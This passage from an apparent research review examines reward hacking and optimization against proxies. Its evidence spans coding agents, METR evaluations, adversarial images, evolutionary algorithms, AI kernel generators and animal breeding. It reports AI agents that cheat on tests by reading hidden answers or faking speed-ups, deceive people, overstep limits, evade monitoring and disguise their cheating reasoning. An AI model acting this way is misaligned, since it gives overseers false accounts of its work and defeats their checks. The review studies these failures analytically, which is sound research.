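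They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy and below 0.1 on the goal. The share of hacks stayed above a quarter only from about step 164, some 60 steps after the goal score peaked. In between, the model wrote more programs that passed the incomplete test set but only part of the complete one. A developer who watched only for hacks would have missed the point where the goal score began to fall.

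Beigi and colleagues changed the reward during training, which bears on whether people can correct a proxy in time. When they fixed two of the three weaknesses at around step 180, the model switched to exploiting the third. Rewarding the true goal instead cut hacks from 40% of programs to 6% within 20 steps, and honest solutions recovered. But when they brought back the flawed proxy after 80 steps on the true goal, hacks returned to a quarter of all programs in only 22 steps.

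Beigi and colleagues also varied model size and described the result as a threshold. By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of programs from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Three points are too few to establish a threshold, and these fit a steady rise about as well. The rate rose by 18 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and by 17 between the last two. A very small model may also fail to cheat because it can't write a program that passes the proxy tests, either honestly or by cheating.

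Size does not predict cheating in the arithmetic puzzle either. Without the prepared examples, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to cheat, while the 7-billion-parameter version did not. Llama models of about the larger size hacked nearly half the time on Beigi and colleagues' problems, so resistance on one task may not carry over to another.

### Cheating in METR's evaluations

Both training studies used small models and flaws that the researchers knew about. The evaluator METR (2026) found similar behaviour in a leading commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, without planting any flaws. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026 it reported that Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some runs, the model obtained information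 about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the task.

METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
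| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure treats the raw score as the goal. The lowest may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding the runs left no data for several informative long tasks, and the suite has few long tasks. METR says 31 of its 228 tasks take a person at least eight hours, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that five take at least 16. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

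METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 report that assesses the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during February and March. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to have finished. Some apparently successful runs on long tasks turned out to involve cheating. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

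These evaluations depend on cooperation from the developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists both the Sol evaluation and a September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the Sol post, but METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

### Rates across tests and model generations

Comparing such results by model could show whether cheating increases as models improve. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an advocacy group, collects many of the published rates. Rogero cites a METR test on recreating programs, a study by the code-editor company Cursor of solutions to a public benchmark, and an analysis by the research group Transluce of real coding sessions. The table sets their figures beside two from the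 training studies.

| Source and model | Behaviour | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempted cheating | About 80% | Attempts |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 | Looking up a known solution | 63% | Successful solutions |
| Khalifa and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model | Writing code to fit the visible tests | 41% | Solutions passing those tests |
| Beigi and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model | Passing the proxy, failing the goal | 65% | All programs |
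| Transluce, various agents | Severe overselling or evasion of monitoring | Nearly 2% | Transcripts of real sessions |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because each counts a different behaviour out of a different total. Even with one definition of cheating, the choice of total can reverse a comparison. Suppose models A and B each make 100 attempts. A passes the visible tests 20 times, ten of them by cheating, and B passes 80 times, 20 of them by cheating. B's cheating rate is higher than A's as a share of attempts (20% against 10%) but lower as a share of passes (25% against 50%). Khalifa and colleagues prefer to use the share of passes, because the share of attempts would make a model that fails every visible test look perfectly honest.

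Test suites also differ in how easy they are to cheat on, how hard they are to pass honestly and how well the evaluators detect cheating. The wording of the prompt can affect how often a model cheats. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

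For similar reasons, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) do not calculate a pooled effect in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They treat the cases of cheating METR has described as examples, not as estimates of how often leading models cheat.

Comparisons within a single test suite are safer, but they show conflicting trends across model generations. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, whose tasks can be passed only by cheating, found the same general trend, except among Claude models. SpecBench suggested the opposite, though the gap it measures reflects inability as well as cheating. Each exception involves a single developer's models, which suggests that training choices may matter as much as capability, but the developer differs between Cursor's results and ImpossibleBench's.

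Developers' countermeasures have partly worked. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked one route to known solutions, its agents looked for ways around the block. The team later found that penalizing specific patterns of cheating during training reduced the behaviour without eliminating it. Anthropic found that models that had learned to reward hack also became more deceptive, and that further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

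A lower detected rate of cheating in a newer model can also mean that the model hides its cheating better. Rogero cites OpenAI experiments in which models punished for reasoning openly about cheating kept cheating and learned to disguise the reasoning. METR is therefore somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, and would worry more about a successor that showed much less misbehavior. Concealment can't explain why removing the cheating examples helped in the arithmetic puzzle, because the researchers checked every answer exactly and true success went up.

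## Images optimized against trained classifiers

Coding agents usually take many attempts to find a way around their tests, but a single calculation can be enough to find a way around an image classifier. An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and gives each label in a fixed set, such as "panda" or "bus", a confidence between 0 and 100%. When someone alters a picture to raise the confidence for "panda", that confidence is the proxy, and the goal is a picture that shows a panda, which people can check by looking.

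The optimizer uses the gradient, a list with one slope for each pixel value. The slope measures how fast the confidence rises as that pixel gets brighter. The optimizer brightens the pixels with positive slopes, darkens those with negative slopes, and may then recalculate the gradient and repeat. During training, developers adjust the network until it gives high confidence to photographs of pandas. Training doesn't determine how much confidence the network gives to pictures unlike those photographs, and the optimizer can search among them.

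### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Their changes to photographs were hardly visible, but AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled the altered photographs "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The researchers called such pictures adversarial examples.

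Random noise did far less damage than optimized distortion. On handwritten digits, optimized distortion averaging about 0.06 made two small networks misread every digit. Random noise about five times as large made them misread only 5% and 4% of the digits. When the noise was so strong that people could hardly read the digits, accuracy was still 51%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to one step. If J is the network's error on a picture x, their method adds

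ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

which moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. With ε at 0.25, which leaves handwritten digits easy for people to read, a network that had misread about 1% of them misread 89.4%. Its average confidence in these cases was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one step with ε at 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%.

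The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Kurakin and colleagues found error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, for single steps of 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. The gap opened almost at once and barely widened with larger steps. It also has a ceiling, because the network's confidence can't exceed 100%. These attacks produce nearly the widest possible gap, but there is no turning point after which the goal falls, since a photograph of a bus that the network labels "ostrich" showed no ostrich before the attack either.

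### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If n pixels each move by ε in the direction that raises the score, and their weights have an average magnitude of m, the score rises by εmn.

Suppose a linear classifier gives each of a picture's 10,000 pixels a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. A photograph of a bus gets a panda score of −5, which the logistic function converts to a confidence of 0.7%. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. The score is now 5 and the confidence 99.3%, although each pixel has changed by only 1% of its range.

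If the pixels move by the same amount in random directions, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total is then εm√n, or 0.1, and the confidence stays below 1%.

| Pixels | Rise in score when every change is in the right direction | Typical change in score when directions are random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Trying more random patterns hardly raises the score. In the picture with 10,000 pixels, the best of a billion random patterns would raise it by only about 0.6, while one gradient calculation raises it by 10. This may partly explain why true quality declines so much more slowly when developers optimize against reward models by best-of-n sampling.

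Real networks are not linear, and the linear explanation is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the direction of a one-step attack than along random directions, contrary to the explanation's assumption. Still, many small changes can add up without perfect linearity, and the success of one-step attacks shows that the slope at the starting point is often enough to find a change that fools the classifier.

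### Confident labels for unrecognizable pictures

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) optimized images without requiring them to stay close to a real photograph. People could not recognize the resulting pictures, but networks labelled them with over 99% confidence. One method followed the gradient until the confidence reached 99.99%. The other, artificial evolution, made random changes and kept the highest-scoring pictures, without using a gradient.

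One version of the evolutionary algorithm set each pixel separately and mostly produced static. The other combined simple mathematical patterns, producing images with stripes, symmetry and repetition.

| Training pictures | How evolution built new ones | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| Handwritten digits | From patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
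| ImageNet photographs | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet photographs | From patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The ImageNet results show that collapse does not always take only a few steps. Without a gradient, the search needed thousands of generations, and after 20,000 generations of changing single pixels it had reached 99% confidence for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. Setting every pixel separately worked much less well than combining patterns, even though it can produce any image.

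The patterns could also have served the goal, since visitors to the website PicBreeder had bred recognizable objects from the same kind of patterns by choosing the pictures they liked. Evolution guided by a classifier's confidence instead mostly found a few distinctive features of each object, such as the orange of a starfish on the blue of water or the red stitching of a baseball.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried to correct the proxy by retraining the networks with the unrecognizable pictures as an extra class. For digits, evolution still found new pictures that the network classified with 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had partly learned to detect the style of the patterns. It put 45 of 70 PicBreeder pictures that people could recognize in the extra class.

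### Optimizing against robust classifiers

Adversarial training corrects the proxy more directly. At each training step, the developer finds a small change to an image that increases the network's error, then trains the network to label the changed image correctly. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error rate under a one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%.

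A classifier is robust if it keeps the right label under small changes of this kind. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that optimizing images against robust classifiers improved the goal as well. They started from blurry seeds with the average colours and shapes of a class, followed the gradient for 60 steps, and produced recognizable images of dogs, birds and cliffs.

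They also changed photographs into other classes over 500 steps, and the results resembled the new class. The steps allowed a total distance of 300, measured as the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, while adversarial training had covered distances of only 3.5. The greatest possible distance between two pictures of that size is about 388, so the optimizer could have reached almost any picture. The network that produced the ImageNet pictures classified only 45% of photographs correctly, so a proxy doesn't have to be especially accurate to withstand strong optimization.

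The measures of quality gave conflicting results, however. On the Inception Score, which uses a classifier's confidence to rate pictures, the ImageNet results scored 259, compared with 233 for a leading image generator and 332 for real photographs. On the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of pictures with real ones and is better when lower, they scored 36.0, compared with the generator's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the pictures raised the Inception Score partly as adversarial examples would, so the score overstated their quality.

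A robust classifier can also learn the wrong feature. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, but it appeared to associate horses with blue sky, and optimizing images against it did not turn zebras into plausible horses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and reaches the more general conclusion stated in its title.

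Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, got much worse pictures from robust classifiers. For each of 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from ordinary to highly robust, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%, with no limit on how far the image could move from its starting point. Most of the results looked like noise, and the few recognizable animals all came from the most robust networks.

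The different methods may explain the different results. Santurkar and colleagues started from seeds that already had some features of the class, while Salvatore and colleagues started from noise. Robust CIFAR-10 networks also assign only 60% to 70% confidence to real photographs that they classify correctly, so demanding 90% pushes the proxy beyond the level that real photographs usually reach. No experiment has separated the effect of the starting image from that of the confidence target.

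Salvatore and colleagues also measured how much freedom a classifier leaves the optimizer by estimating, for each class, the number of independent directions in which the accepted pictures vary. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 directions, while the pictures that an ordinary network accepted with over 90% confidence varied in about 3,060. For the most robust networks, the figure was about 250, which is far lower than for the ordinary network but still far higher than for real photographs.

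### Guidance strength in image generators

Another way to restrain an optimizer is to confine it to realistic pictures. A diffusion model generates a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, each step also follows a classifier's gradient towards a chosen label. The user sets the guidance strength, so researchers can plot picture quality against it.

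To see what guidance strength does in a simplified case, suppose pictures of bears differ only in the size of the dark patches around the eyes, on a scale where pandas average 1 and other bears average −1. Both groups are equally common and have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect classifier's confidence that a bear with patch size x is a panda is then 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ). Guidance of strength s multiplies the probability of each panda picture by this confidence raised to the power s.

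| Guidance strength | Most likely patch size | Classifier's confidence | Real pandas with larger patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 88% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 91% | 43% |
| 10 | 1.7 | 97% | 25% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% | 7% |

The pictures turn into caricatures as guidance gets stronger, but only slowly, because the generator makes extreme patches improbable. An optimizer without a generator would keep enlarging the patches as long as that raised the classifier's confidence. The pictures also become more alike, and at a guidance strength of 100 their spread is about half that of real panda photos.

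In this example, guidance only makes the pictures less typical, because the generator was already perfect. Real generators also produce blurred or confused pictures, and applying some guidance removes them. Dhariwal and Nichol found that stronger guidance made pictures fit their labels better but vary less, and that FID, which reflects both, was best at an intermediate strength. As with reward models, results improve and then worsen as optimization increases, but here the decline comes mainly from a loss of variety, and individual pictures can remain recognizable.

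The quality of the proxy also matters. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images when the guiding classifier is robust than when it is not, given the same starting noise and label.

### Robust accuracy and its predicted ceiling

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount. Testers estimate it by running a set of strong attacks. The true figure may be lower, because a better attack could succeed where these failed.

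Robust accuracy, the share of images a classifier labels correctly when they are altered to fool it, remains far below ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies of 26% to 64% when pixel values can change by up to 4 levels out of 255. These classifiers also do worse on unaltered photographs, labeling 50% to 84% correctly, compared with 94% for an ordinary reference model.

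Larger changes to an image reduce a classifier's accuracy more. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one small network design with adversarial training. Accuracy was 47% when pixel values could change by up to 8 levels, 22% at 16 levels, and 11% at 32, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, about 3 points above the previous record. To estimate how far this could go, they trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures and fitted the formula

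loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, but E remains. With training pictures of perfect quality, the fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

That ceiling is extrapolated far beyond the networks trained so far. The best one took just over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Better training methods could change both the computation needed and the ceiling.

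Three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network, and on average they got about 64% right. If they had also recognized every picture the network got right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. But that assumption is generous, and three colleagues are a tiny sample. The attack also targeted the network, so people might do worse on pictures optimized to fool people.

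Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same new label. For example, a picture that began as a horse might now look like a different animal. In these cases the optimizer raised the proxy by achieving the goal, a picture that shows the new class, but the test still counts the result as an error by the network. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

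Later evidence on scale comes from text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training a spam classifier needs before a gradient-guided attack succeeds less than 10% of the time. The smallest model needed about 0.3% of its original training compute, and the largest needed 0.03%. Models trained only against a weaker attack, based on random changes, missed the target at every size. The strength of the final attack stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show whether defenders could keep up with stronger attackers.

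### From pictures to plans

We may learn little from these tests about an AI system that chooses plans. The attacker in a robustness test knows the classifier's gradient, can change thousands of pixel values independently, and has to stay close to a photograph whose label is already known. The world limits what a planner can do, and the planner usually has no gradient for the judgement of the people who assess its plans. A robust accuracy of 64% therefore doesn't mean that a planner would fool its assessors 36% of the time.

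Salvatore and colleagues reply that adversarial examples are a warm-up problem for alignment, because both require good behaviour over an exponentially large space of inputs. They expect alignment may be even harder. The unrecognizable pictures that Nguyen and colleagues made support this view, since they did not depend on staying close to a photograph. A network trained to score plans will also score plans unlike any in its training data, and it may score some bad ones very highly. Kwa and colleagues found a similar case in text, an improbable string that a reward model scored highly.

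The reply makes it plausible that bad plans with high scores exist, but not that a planner would find them. A planner that picks from plans people might ordinarily make resembles the guided image generator, so its plans would probably grow strange only slowly as it optimized harder. A planner that can assemble any sequence of actions and predict how each change will affect its score is more like the gradient attacks, and could find a bad plan with a high score after very little search.

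## Artificial evolution and program search

An evolutionary algorithm optimizes without a gradient and without predicting what any change will do. It makes many variants and keeps the ones that score well:

1. Start with a population of candidates, such as random designs for a walking robot.
2. Score each candidate with a fitness function, a formula that the experimenter writes to represent the goal.
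3. Keep the candidates with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors with random changes, sometimes combining parts of two survivors.
5. Score the new generation and repeat.

In artificial evolution, the fitness function is the proxy, and the number of candidates scored measures optimization power. The process resembles breeding animals and crops, but simulated creatures live under whatever physics someone has programmed, including any errors in it.

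### High fitness without the intended result

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 accounts of evolutionary algorithms that surprised the people who ran them. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks. Their fitness was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and Sims hoped they would learn to walk or crawl. Instead they grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims had to let each creature settle before he began measuring its speed.

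Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some scored well by growing into towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump almost ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked off and toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air.

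GenProg repairs faulty software by evolution, using the number of tests passed as the fitness. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and all the other candidates perfect scores.

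Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received those inputs.

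Ofria changed the test inputs to match those of the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms then evolved to perform them only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent.

Gao and colleagues thought their language models were too weak to show adversarial effects. Ofria's organisms had no purposes, yet selection led them to behave as if they were hiding from an examiner. A system may therefore evade a test without understanding that it is being tested.

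### What the anecdotes show about strength

The collection shows that such exploits exist and that weak search can find them. In some cases the exploit was much easier to find than a real solution. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cables that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the stored value overflowed and became zero, which the simulator scored as a gentle stop.

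The anecdotes can't show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They didn't ask for reports of experiments that had gone as planned. The published literature has the opposite bias, because researchers usually fix a faulty fitness function, run the experiment again and describe only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them.

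A suspiciously good score isn't proof of an exploit, because many of the surprises in the collection were successes. Babak Hodjat's system, for example, solved a signal-routing problem with what seemed to be too few rules. He suspected a fault in the scoring and tested every possible case, but the solutions were all correct.

Few of the accounts vary the population size or the number of generations, so most can't show whether exploits become more common as optimization gets stronger. In theory, a longer search should find more exploits, just as drawing more outputs made the rare fault more likely to appear in the worked model. Selection would then spread an exploit through the population. But evolved variants descend from earlier winners, so they are not independent draws, and we can't tell from an anecdote how rare the exploit was.

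There is a similar lack of evidence about how a simulator's accuracy affects exploits. Nick Cheney's simulator used larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have very few cells, which let them sink into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them out again with enough force to propel them. Cheney and his colleagues then changed the time steps, raised the minimum body size and damped contact with the ground. Coarse simulation made this exploit possible, but one case can't show how exploits vary with accuracy.

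The anecdotes also provide little evidence of net loss, because a population of random creatures can't walk or jump to begin with and so has little ability to lose.

### Mazes where a better score leads to a dead end

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) came closer to measuring the effect of stronger optimization because they set a fixed budget and counted every run. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The fitness function rewarded finishing closer to the exit, measured in a straight line through any walls.

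They compared this with novelty search, which rewards a robot for finishing far from where other robots have finished. Novelty search does not use the distance to the exit, and the experimenters check only whether a robot has reached the exit. As a control, they ran evolution with random scores.

| Maze | Solved with fitness | Solved with novelty | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
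| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, fitness search needed about three times as many evaluations as novelty search. In the hard maze, it did no better than a search that scored candidates at random. Lehman and Stanley report that the pattern was stable after 75,000 of the 250,000 evaluations allowed per run, so continuing the same search did almost nothing to help reach the goal.

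This failure differs from the one in Sims's experiment because a robot at the exit gets the highest possible fitness, so the best result under the proxy is also the best result under the goal. Suppose a dead end lies 10 units from the exit, and the only route out of it passes a point 50 units from the exit. A robot that gets partway along that route scores worse than one that stays in the dead end, so selection discards it. A stronger optimizer that could plan the whole route would get a better score and also achieve the goal. The result is evidence against relying on a misleading score, but not evidence that the gap grows with optimization.

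Novelty is also a proxy, and it worked poorly in the maze without outer walls. Robots there could keep finding new places to finish by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. The search method was the same, but the larger space cut success from 39 of 40 runs to 5 of 100.

*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious an objective is, the less information its score gives about how to reach it. If so, some ambitious proxies may fail because the search gets stuck long before it can exploit them.

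### Language models that write the variants

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind (2025), uses language models to propose changes instead. An automatic checker runs and scores each new program, and the next round starts from the better ones.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In most of these, the goal is to find an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible. They usually evolved programs that search for the object, rather than the object itself, and gave each program a fixed time to run, such as 100 seconds. One call to a language model could therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates.

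According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved on the best known result in 23 problems, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. On one problem with a simple score, Georgiev and colleagues also varied the amount of parallel computing. Runs with 20 processor threads beat the best published result much sooner than runs with two, though they used more language-model calls in total. When the checker is sound, the score is the goal itself, so stronger optimization gives better mathematics.

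Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One such fault was checking a condition at only some points when it had to hold everywhere. They don't report in their conclusions how often this happened.

For example, suppose a function must never be negative, but the checker tests it only at whole numbers. The function 1 − 100·sin²(πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it drops to −99 halfway between them. If the checker also tests the halfway points, 1 − 100·sin²(2πx) passes instead. Testing more points still leaves untested points where a function can be negative, while a proof that the function is never negative rules this out.

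Rounding creates similar loopholes. In one problem, the team wanted a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The checker accepted distances as equal if they agreed to a high precision, and AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same place, where the differences were too small to detect.

Exact arithmetic prevents this, but it is slower, so the search can test fewer candidates in the same time. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast checker that rounds numbers with one that uses exact fractions. They also worked on the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can slide around a corner in a corridor. Their checker counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement, and with it AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa.

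An unexpected score could also be right, as in Hodjat's case. For one problem about polynomials, the team thought they knew the full range of possible values, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested a larger one. The team found that they had overlooked a consequence of their own conditions. This led them to propose two inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

### Programs that only seem faster

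A program's speed is harder to check than a mathematical inequality. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolution to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The company withdrew some of its speed-up claims after outside users found that the system had exploited the code that checked its kernels.

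*Kevin* (2025) describes one such fault in KernelBench, a public benchmark for kernels. The benchmark ran a correct reference program before the new kernel, and the kernel's output could be assigned the same block of memory, which still held the correct answer. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer could leave the rest of the memory untouched and pass. Running the new kernel first fixed the fault.

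*EvoEngineer* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much exploits had inflated Sakana's results. The original results counted 63 tasks as successes, with a median speed 1.13 times that of standard code. When *EvoEngineer* reran the released kernels, only 22 tasks succeeded, and the median speed was 0.82 times that of standard code. The original scoring scripts were not public, so differences in scoring may explain some of the change.

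With the fault repaired, a new run of the whole method reached a median of 1.10 times the speed of standard code and 1.19 times the speed of a compiled version. The method therefore did advance its goal of faster code, though only modestly.

Sakana also rebuilt its checker. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with more varied tests and added language models that look for incorrect kernels. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), Lange, Sun and colleagues found kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some stored the outputs for particular inputs, and others relied on assumptions about their input values.

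Later systems found other weaknesses. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports agents that exploited how benchmarks measure time. A graphics processor can handle several queues of work at once, and some kernels moved their work to a queue that the timer did not cover. Benchmarks time a kernel by running it repeatedly, so other kernels saved the first answer and returned it on every later run. The new benchmark defends against these exploits and also checks whether critical functions have stayed at the same memory address.

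The later exploits therefore targeted the timing measurement rather than the correctness check. However, the agents and benchmarks also differed, so the sequence doesn't show that repairing one fault caused the next exploit, or that stronger agents exploit more. Showing either would require running the same search at several strengths against each version of a checker and counting the exploits.

Some developers now treat a sudden improvement as a warning. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trains a model by reinforcement learning instead of evolution, uses a second model to inspect the code whenever the reward jumps. The second model compares the code with the three most similar cases in a growing database of known exploits. Training also shrinks sharp reward increases so that one extraordinary result has less influence. These precautions suit exploits like the fake 50-fold speed-ups. They would be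 less likely to catch a new exploit that makes a kernel look 5% faster, since real improvements are often about that size.

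## Selective breeding of animals and crops

Breeders follow the same steps as an evolutionary algorithm, but with living animals and plants. The proxy is the trait they select for, such as milk yield or weight at eight weeks. The goal is usually an animal that is also healthy, fertile and profitable over its whole life. Breeders can state exactly how strictly they chose the parents and for how many generations. They can also use quantitative genetics to predict how much selecting for one trait will change others.

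### Two formulas

Cows differ in milk yield partly because of their genes and partly because of feed, illness and other circumstances. An animal's breeding value is the expected performance of its offspring. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, defines heritability (h²) as the variance in breeding values divided by the total variance in the trait.

Selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the population average. Keeping the top 10% of a normally distributed population gives an i of about 1.755. The average of the next generation then changes by

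direct response = i h² σ,

where σ is the trait's standard deviation.

Selection also changes traits that breeders ignore, if their breeding values have a correlation with those of the selected trait. This genetic correlation, rG, arises when the same genes affect both traits, or when genes for one tend to accompany genes for the other. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives the change in an unselected trait Y when breeders select on X:

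correlated response = i hX hY rG σY.

Here hX and hY are the square roots of the two heritabilities.

Suppose milk yield has a heritability of 0.30 and fertility 0.04, with a genetic correlation of −0.3 between them. Keeping the top 10% of animals for yield raises yield by 1.755 × 0.30 = 0.53 standard deviations a generation. Fertility changes by 1.755 × 0.548 × 0.2 × (−0.3) ≈ −0.06 standard deviations. These values are realistic. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites a heritability of 0.04 for the pregnancy rate of US cows, and unfavourable correlations of 0.15 to 0.37 between protein yield and measures of fertility.

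| Share kept as parents | Selection intensity | Gain in yield | Loss of fertility | Loss per unit of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

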